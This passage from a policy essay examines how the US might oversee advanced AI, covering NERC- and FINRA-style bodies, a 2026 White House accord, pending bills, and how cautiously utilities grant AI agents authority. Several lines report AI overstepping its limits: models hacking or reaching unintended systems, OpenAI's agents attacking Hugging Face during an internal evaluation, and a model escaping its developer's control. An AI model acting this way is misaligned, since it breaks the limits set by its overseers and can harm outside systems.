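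Speed and accountability conflict because a body that the agency supervises loosely may be unlawful, while close supervision may make it as slow as the bureaucracy it was meant to avoid.

NERC is in a better position than FINRA on penalties, since it sends them to FERC for review and its usual sanction is a fine that leaves the utility in business. But Thomas reports that some courts have suggested a supervising agency must be able to edit a private body's rules, and FERC cannot edit NERC's. If that view prevails, an AI oversight body modeled on NERC would have a legal weakness that one modeled on FINRA would not.

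The Cato article proposes several smaller private bodies, each answering to an agency that already has expertise in its subject. CISA might oversee one for cybersecurity, and the Department of Health and Human Services one for biological risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a technical office in the Commerce Department, would define which models are covered and set minimum tests. The private bodies would test and audit, but keeping a model off the market would require a government decision or prompt government review. The article concedes that developers might look for the most lenient evaluator. Another problem is that a general-purpose model would fall under most of these bodies at once, so each new version might need several approvals.

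Others prefer a public regulator. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency, rather than borrow forms built for other industries, and to have it also handle competition and data protection. Thomas replies that such an agency could work in theory, but that Congress does not let civil servants earn $1 million a year, roughly what he thinks good AI engineers cost. *Governing AI Without Agencies* makes a similar forecast because court decisions have made agency rules easier to challenge, and it expects self-regulation to be a main form of AI governance in the near term. Some conservatives dislike the whole idea. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) notes that the Examiner had published a case for abolishing FINRA a year earlier, but suggests that a similar body might suit AI.

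### Paying for the evaluators

Industry funding creates a conflict of interest even if nobody on the board is biased. Nguyen and colleagues compare it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. An agency that gave harsh ratings risked losing the work.

They would separate three jobs. Funders outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software. Research institutes and non-profit groups with a record of public-interest work would run the evaluations. Companies would commit funding and access to their models together, for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. This arrangement is more independent than NERC's, where the companies that must follow a standard also draft it and vote on it.

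Thomas would raise the money through a charge on companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. That would make the body less dependent on any one developer. Some of the money would still come directly from developers, since Google and some other large suppliers of computing power also build models.

Neither NERC nor FINRA offers much guidance on how a body overseeing AI could keep sensitive information secure. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. A test of whether a model can plan a biological attack could produce such information, and a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies.

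### The White House accord and NERC's voluntary years

The administration has so far chosen something much lighter than either model. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The companies promised four layers of control:

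- monitoring of models during training and deployment, partly to stop them from hacking or reaching systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team to confirm that the monitoring works and to fix problems;
- an outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board of directors to review the audits and enforce repairs.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Baker Botts found no formal way to enforce it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies and the White House agreed on dates on 3 December. Each company should have its internal team and outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

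NERC's rules were also voluntary from 1968 until 2007, and its members relied on peer pressure. The accord has some advantages, since it requires an outside auditor and a board committee from the start. But NERC's members shared written criteria, whereas the accord leaves companies to set their own internal standards. The accord also does not cover the rest of the industry.

After the 2003 blackout, NERC could criticise the companies that had broken its rules but could not fine them. If one of the six AI companies skipped its audit, the other five could likewise only complain. The FTC, which is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, might be able to charge a company with deception for announcing controls it did not have.

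A voluntary stage could have stronger incentives than NERC's did. Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor an early version of the AI body, exempt from competition law, and that the government buy only from developers that meet the body's standards. A developer that left would lose federal contracts, though this would matter little to one with few government customers.

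### Bills for the new Congress

At the start of December 2026, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Under the bill's text, licensed private organisations, rather than a single industry body, would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework, governance and handling of risks were adequate (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*). Congress's audit office would report every year on whether these organisations were still independent of the industry.

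The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would extend to development and to a company's internal use (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026), which matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

Anthropic has sent members of Congress its own draft bill. As described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it follows a framework limited to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review these companies regularly and would have to report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours. The government could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that it posed a foreseeable,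 near-term danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

The bills also differ over state laws. Anthropic's draft would override some of them. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports, but in November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

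Some proposals are more radical. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. Representative Pramila Jayapal has outlined federal charters like those of national banks. An AI company worth at least $1 billion would need Congress's approval to operate, renewed every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

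Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so any AI law will need Republican support. Future committee leaders have also lobbied against a special AI panel to protect their jurisdiction. Any bill the outgoing Congress does not pass will lapse in early January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

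### Permission to release and permission to act

Most of these proposals concern whether a model is safe enough to build or release. An organisation separately decides how much authority to give a model each time it connects the model to its systems. The same certified model could draft letters in one company and open breakers in another. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several bills on AI agents that come closer to addressing the decision about authority.

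| Proposal | What it would control | Effect on an agent's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Google's FARO | Developers' safety practices before a release | None directly |
| White House accord | Developers' monitoring of their own models | Covers unintended access, not access a customer grants |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers' safety practices; emergency suspension | Can stop a model, but does not grade what it may do |
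| AI Kill Switch Act | Covered companies' ability to shut a system down | Requires a way to stop an agent, with no limit on its earlier actions |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Liability of an agent's operators and developers for hacking | Gives both a reason to limit it |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Standards for organisations that use agents, with several layers of security | The closest to a rule on authority |
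| AI AGENT Act | Verified agents' access to large online platforms | Would widen what agents can do |

The Stop Rogue AI Act comes closest to NERC's model because its standards would address the organisation that uses the agent, much as NERC's address the utility. However, the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write them, and because the institute is not a regulator, the standards would be voluntary unless another law or agency required them. Even with good security, a utility would still have to decide whether its agent should need approval before switching a line.

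Anthropic's draft shows how focusing on models can miss an important case. If a utility let an agent switch lines alone and it blacked out several states by mistake, the damage could easily exceed $1 billion. But the agent would not have used a biological weapon, attacked a computer system or escaped anyone's control. The utility had given it the authority to switch lines, so the draft's power to halt a model would probably not apply.

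A closer copy of NERC would start by listing the kinds of action that could do serious harm, such as switching high-voltage lines or shutting down a hospital's systems. It would then register organisations that let AI take those actions without approval. Before an agent started, its owner would file the permitted commands, the evidence for each, the fallback and the effects of a mistaken action. Somebody with no stake in the agent would have to approve the file, and the owner would file again after a significant change. None of the proposals above includes such a procedure.

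A single national body would struggle to oversee AI autonomy. NERC registers somewhat more than 1,800 companies, while the organisations using AI agents could number in the hundreds of thousands. Regulators that already oversee dangerous work are better placed, and NERC's review of remedial action schemes could cover an agent that does the same job as a scheme. That review would not cover an agent that works through an operator's login, though the utility would still be responsible if the agent's actions broke a standard. In much of the economy, such as customer service or software development, no regulator reviews automatic actions before they start, so the company using an agent would still decide how much authority to give it.

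## Whether cautious utilities show how fast AI will gain authority

Utilities have been slow to let AI act without approval, but several of their reasons have little to do with AI or even with the dangers of electricity. Other organisations with a lot to lose may therefore not be as slow.

### Why utilities hold back

Customers notice a blackout far more than a small saving in the cost of running the grid. During the February 2021 blackouts in Texas, ERCOT's operators kept the grid from collapsing. Within about a month, ERCOT's board had still dismissed its chief executive, and all three of the state's utility commissioners had resigned. A manager who hands a decision to new software can expect similar treatment if it fails and little credit if it works.

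Money matters as much as blame. In most American states, a commission sets a utility's prices in a rate case, a formal proceeding in which the utility justifies its spending. The basic formula is:

annual revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate of return × rate base)

Suppose an AI agent cuts a utility's operating costs by $10 million a year after covering its own cost, and the next rate case is three years away. The utility keeps $30 million. The commission then lowers its allowed operating costs, and customers get the $10 million a year from then on. A new $100 million substation would instead add to the rate base, the value of the equipment on which the utility may earn a return. At 7 per cent, the return would be $7 million in the first year and about $140 million over 40 years, although much of that pays lenders and shareholders for the use of their money. The utility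 therefore has a steadier reason to build the substation than to buy the agent.

A commission can also refuse to let a utility charge customers for spending that the commission considers imprudent. Shareholders may then pay for a failed AI project, while customers get most of the benefit of a successful one.

Legal risk adds to utilities' caution. NERC can fine a utility for breaking its standards, and Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) raises the unsettled question of whether a violation caused by an AI system's decision carries the same legal exposure as one caused by a person's. Power stations that have promised to be available during shortages also face financial penalties if an AI system's bidding or scheduling leaves them unable to deliver. No state commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations by August 2026.

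These pressures affect some utilities more than others. Stewart and colleagues observe that many smaller utilities, which are less closely regulated, adopted cloud computing quickly, and think the same is probably true of AI. Smaller utilities also have less room to experiment and less power to make suppliers change a product, so they could end up using more AI with less control over it.

Some of the delay comes from inadequate infrastructure. Yingchen Zhang of Utilidata, which puts AI software into electricity meters, told Utility Dive that algorithms already produce useful suggestions but utilities lack the communications and equipment to act on them.

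### Phasor measurement since 1988

The history of the phasor measurement unit shows how long utilities can take to adopt a useful instrument. The unit records the voltage at one point on the grid, including its phase, which is how far the alternating voltage is through its cycle at a given instant. The difference in phase between two distant points indicates how much strain the lines between them are under.

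Comparing the two points requires very accurate clocks. At 60 hertz, a full 360-degree cycle takes about 16.7 milliseconds, so a clock error of one millisecond shifts the reading by 21.6 degrees, enough to hide a serious problem. A satellite-synchronised clock accurate to a microsecond cuts the error to about 0.02 degrees.

Arun Phadke's group at Virginia Tech built the first of these units in 1988, and manufacturers were selling them by the early 1990s. In 2009 North America still had only about 200, many of them for research. The task force that investigated the 2003 blackout had called for time-synchronised recorders, but installations rose quickly only when federal stimulus grants began paying part of the cost. Utilities had installed more than 1,000 units by the mid-2010s.

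Many control centres now use phasor data to detect power swings and other disturbances, according to Stewart and colleagues, and researchers are exploring machine learning that would flag anomalies automatically. Some utilities have built automatic schemes around the data, but its main use is still to inform people. The Pacific DC Intertie controller, which would have acted on the data continuously, apparently never entered routine service.

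Phasor measurement took about two decades to reach a few hundred sites, and 38 years after its invention its role is still mostly advisory. Federal grants sped up installation without giving the instrument much more authority, so the number of utilities that have bought an AI tool could be a poor guide to what they let it do.

The comparison probably overstates how long AI will take to arrive. A crew must install each phasor unit in a substation and connect it to a fast data network, while an AI feature can arrive in an update to software the utility already uses.

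### What utilities let AI agents do now

Before a power station or data centre connects to the grid, engineers simulate its effects in an interconnection study. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, developed a set of AI agents for this work with engineers at Duke Energy, one of the largest American utilities. T&D World describes a clear division of labour:

1. The agents prepare the data and run the steps of the study, using the utility's own grid models, scripts and engineering standards.
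2. Conventional simulation software calculates what would happen on the grid, and its results are deterministic.
3. Duke's engineers direct the study and make the final decisions.

AWS, which sells the agents, says they cut data preparation from about two weeks to hours. Data preparation is only one part of getting connected, which took a median of more than five years for projects that started operating in 2025. Saving two weeks once would shorten that wait by less than 1 per cent.

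The effect on engineers' time could be larger. Suppose an engineer spends two weeks preparing a study and one week judging the results. If agents did nearly all the preparation, she could judge three studies in the three weeks that one used to take. If her employer then asked for six in that time, she would have half a week for each. The agents would have no more formal authority than before, but more of their work would go through without a close look. Duke says its engineers gain time for judgment and review, but the programme also aims to increase planners' capacity, and the same hours cannot serve both purposes.

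Regulators know little about what other utilities are doing. On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year, starting within 60 days (WXXI News, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026). The utilities must list all their AI uses and supply the policies that govern them (Walton, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, 2026). The commission worries about invented answers, wrongly configured systems, cyberattacks and brittleness, meaning that a system fails when conditions change.

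The commission already knew that Consolidated Edison uses AI in customer service and inspections, that National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to find grid capacity for large new customers, and that the New York Power Authority uses AI to analyse drone data on vegetation. None of these uses involves opening a breaker. But the commission said the full extent of AI use in the state's utilities remained unclear.

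Its definition of AI may make the inventory hard to interpret. The definition covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" affecting real or virtual environments. Taken literally, it could include an overcurrent relay. The reports will be more useful if they also state which systems can act without approval.

Other states have similar gaps. Arizona's commission had already asked utilities how they use AI in forecasting, buying power and planning. In October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned the state's regulator for a review that would list each AI system and its level of human oversight, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

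Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that outputs that are inconsistent or that nobody can audit are holding back wider use of AI by utilities. One expert told her that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". This is one person's judgement, not a survey, but it would be a serious obstacle if true. The owner of a remedial action scheme must analyse every operation of the scheme, and a utility could not do that for an agent whose inputs and actions it had not recorded. Agents can produce detailed transcripts, so better record-keeping could remove much of this obstacle.

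### Faster delegation elsewhere

Software companies have moved much faster than utilities. Anthropic said in *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged into its products and systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Few other companies are likely to match that figure, because Anthropic sells Claude and employs people who are unusually good at using it.

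Large companies in general are also adopting agents. McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. *Preparing Workers for an Uncertain AI Future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that, on the same Census Bureau question, the share of American firms of all sizes using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months.

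None of these figures measures how much authority AI has. A programmer may read every line Claude writes before it is used, which would put Claude on the level of a system that acts only after approval. A company "scaling" agents may let them issue refunds or only draft replies. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Human review could explain part of the gap, as could the other work a release requires.

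### The argument that slow adoption is normal

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the general case for slow delegation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing a method, turning it into a product, and getting people to adopt the product and reorganise their work around it. A better model speeds up invention much more than adoption. Electric motors took roughly 40 years to bring large gains in factories because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them.

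They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because complex models are hard to test for every condition they will meet, and a good score can hide a flaw. Their main example is a tool from Epic, a medical-records company, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but when outside researchers checked it at a hospital, it missed two-thirds of the cases and raised many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting that a doctor had noticed the problem.

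They argue that companies and regulators respond sensibly to failures like this by limiting what the software may do, and that a more capable model still needs testing in real conditions. They also argue that any race to cut corners on safety will differ between industries, so each industry's regulators should deal with it.

The power sector fits this account fairly well. Phasor measurement spread slowly, and Duke's agents leave the calculations to tested software. But relays and load shedding show that a dangerous industry will also give machines drastic powers when people are too slow to act. The grid is better evidence that institutions set the pace of automation than that the pace is always slow.

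The 2026 figures partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. Only about a fifth of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. Programming is harder to reconcile with their view, since Claude went from writing almost none of Anthropic's code to writing a large majority of it in about 15 months. Programmers can run tests and reverse a change, which the doctors using Epic's tool could not always do.

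### Pressures that could speed things up

Competition could lead companies to give AI authority sooner. It has little effect on transmission operators, which have no rivals on their own lines, but owners of power stations compete to sell electricity, and some already use AI to bid into markets. Because these owners keep the profits from good bids, their trading desks may give software more authority than their control rooms do, although a bad trading algorithm could still break market rules.

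Staff shortages affect regulated monopolies too. AWS says that demand for interconnection studies is growing faster than the supply of engineers who can do them, and Fraunhofer's read-only control-room agent was partly a response to the same problem. With too few engineers to check its work, an agent can gain influence even when its permissions stay the same.

Growing demand is the newest pressure on utilities. American electricity use was flat for decades until data centres, factories and electric vehicles all began pushing it up, writes Remi Raphael, chief AI officer at EPRI. According to a commentary in Fortune (2025), utilities had been conservative for good reasons, but market forces were now speeding up innovation faster than regulation ever had. Goldman Sachs expects American data centres to need 66 gigawatts in 2027, up from 31 in 2025, according to Utility Dive. Blackouts helped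 persuade utilities to adopt automatic load shedding, and a prolonged power shortage could make it seem urgent to delegate other decisions to automated systems.

AI may gain some of its new authority outside the utility. Emerald AI sells software that reduces a data centre's electricity use when the utility asks. The utility and the data centre agree beforehand on the largest reduction, the minimum notice, how often reductions can happen and how long they can last. The data centre also sets limits that protect its critical work, and the software then decides how to deliver the reduction. As with an armed remedial action scheme, both parties consent in advance, and the software does not log in to the utility's control system.

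Government is pushing in the same direction through the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which is funding AI for grid operations, faster interconnection studies and real-time support for operators, according to Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026) quotes an Argonne National Laboratory manager who said a new AI model had done grid calculations 4,000 times faster in demonstrations than most utilities can. If that speedup held for contingency analysis, a 50-second check would take about a hundredth of a second. Engineers would still have to show that the fast model was accurate enough to replace the slow one, particularly in unusual conditions.

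### Authority through office software

Utilities may be focusing on the control room while AI gains influence elsewhere in their organisations. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, said in September 2026 that it was buying several hundred licences for Google's Gemini and would use agents to "execute multi-step processes autonomously". It would not say which processes, though its chief financial officer said people would keep responsibility for risk management.

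Office work can affect the grid without controlling any equipment. Santee Cooper is also using a Google weather model to improve its demand forecasts. The utility says a one-degree error can mean a difference of about 100 megawatts in demand, and that running short of power on a very cold or hot day can cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency purchases. If staff always follow the forecast when buying power, the forecasting system in practice determines how much power the utility has available, although its formal role is advisory.

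Utilities also get AI inside products they buy for other reasons. Stewart and colleagues describe how Itron, a maker of smart meters, is adding Nvidia's AI chips to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices, with possible uses including voltage control and fault detection at the edge of the grid. They also report that California's grid operator is piloting an AI assistant to help staff work through outage reports. A utility might evaluate a smart meter only as a metering device and never separately discuss how much authority its software should have.

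This reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is more persuasive than the others because it doesn't depend on utilities becoming less cautious. It is still a conjecture, since Itron's uses are mostly potential and nobody has published a case in which an office agent at a utility gradually gained control over high-voltage equipment.

### Separate predictions for three kinds of work

The causes of caution vary too much between industries for one prediction to cover them all. The entries below are judgements about typical cases.

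| Reason for caution | Grid control room | Hospital | Unregulated software company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame for one bad failure | Severe, and falls on the utility | Severe, but doctors, hospital and supplier may share it | Usually modest |
| Who keeps the savings | Mostly customers, after the next rate case | Depends on how insurers pay | The company |
| Outside approval of spending | Often needed | Rarely needed | Not needed |
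| Penalties for mistakes | NERC fines and costs the utility cannot recover | Malpractice claims and loss of licences | Lost customers and contract claims |
| Chance to undo a mistake | Often none | Sometimes none | Usually good |

The most cautious prediction is that general-purpose models will remain advisers in high-voltage control rooms after they have gained authority in most other work. New York's inventories could support it if several rounds showed no model controlling breakers or generators without approval. The evidence would be stronger if models had passed demanding tests by then, because utilities may otherwise be withholding authority only because the models are unreliable. The prediction would be weaker if a reliability coordinator approved a scheme run by a general-purpose model. It would also be weaker if records showed that operators accept nearly every recommendation within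 seconds, since a model could then be making the decisions in practice.

*Other critical infrastructure.* Water companies, hospitals, railways and banks all worry about serious failures, but they answer to different regulators and keep different shares of any savings. AI's authority will therefore probably grow at very different rates across them, and fastest where the organisation keeps the gains and can correct its errors. Researchers could test this by comparing organisations that use the same tools under different rules. If small, lightly regulated utilities gave agents more authority than large ones did, regulation would look like an important cause of the delay, although the small utilities' lower staffing could also explain the difference. Britain's regulator lets electricity network companies keep a share of what they save during price controls that last several years. If those companies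 were just as slow to give agents authority, the loss of savings to customers would be a weaker explanation for the delay.

AI will probably gain authority much sooner in unregulated work, such as software development and customer service, than in control rooms, wherever mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. Rising adoption figures are consistent with this prediction but don't confirm it. Better evidence would be the share of agents' actions that no person approves beforehand, measured in the same companies each year and separated by how much harm a mistake could cause. Permissions that companies withdrew after accidents should count too. In September 2026, OpenAI paused tool use by its most capable models, which showed that authority can shrink quickly even where no regulator requires it.
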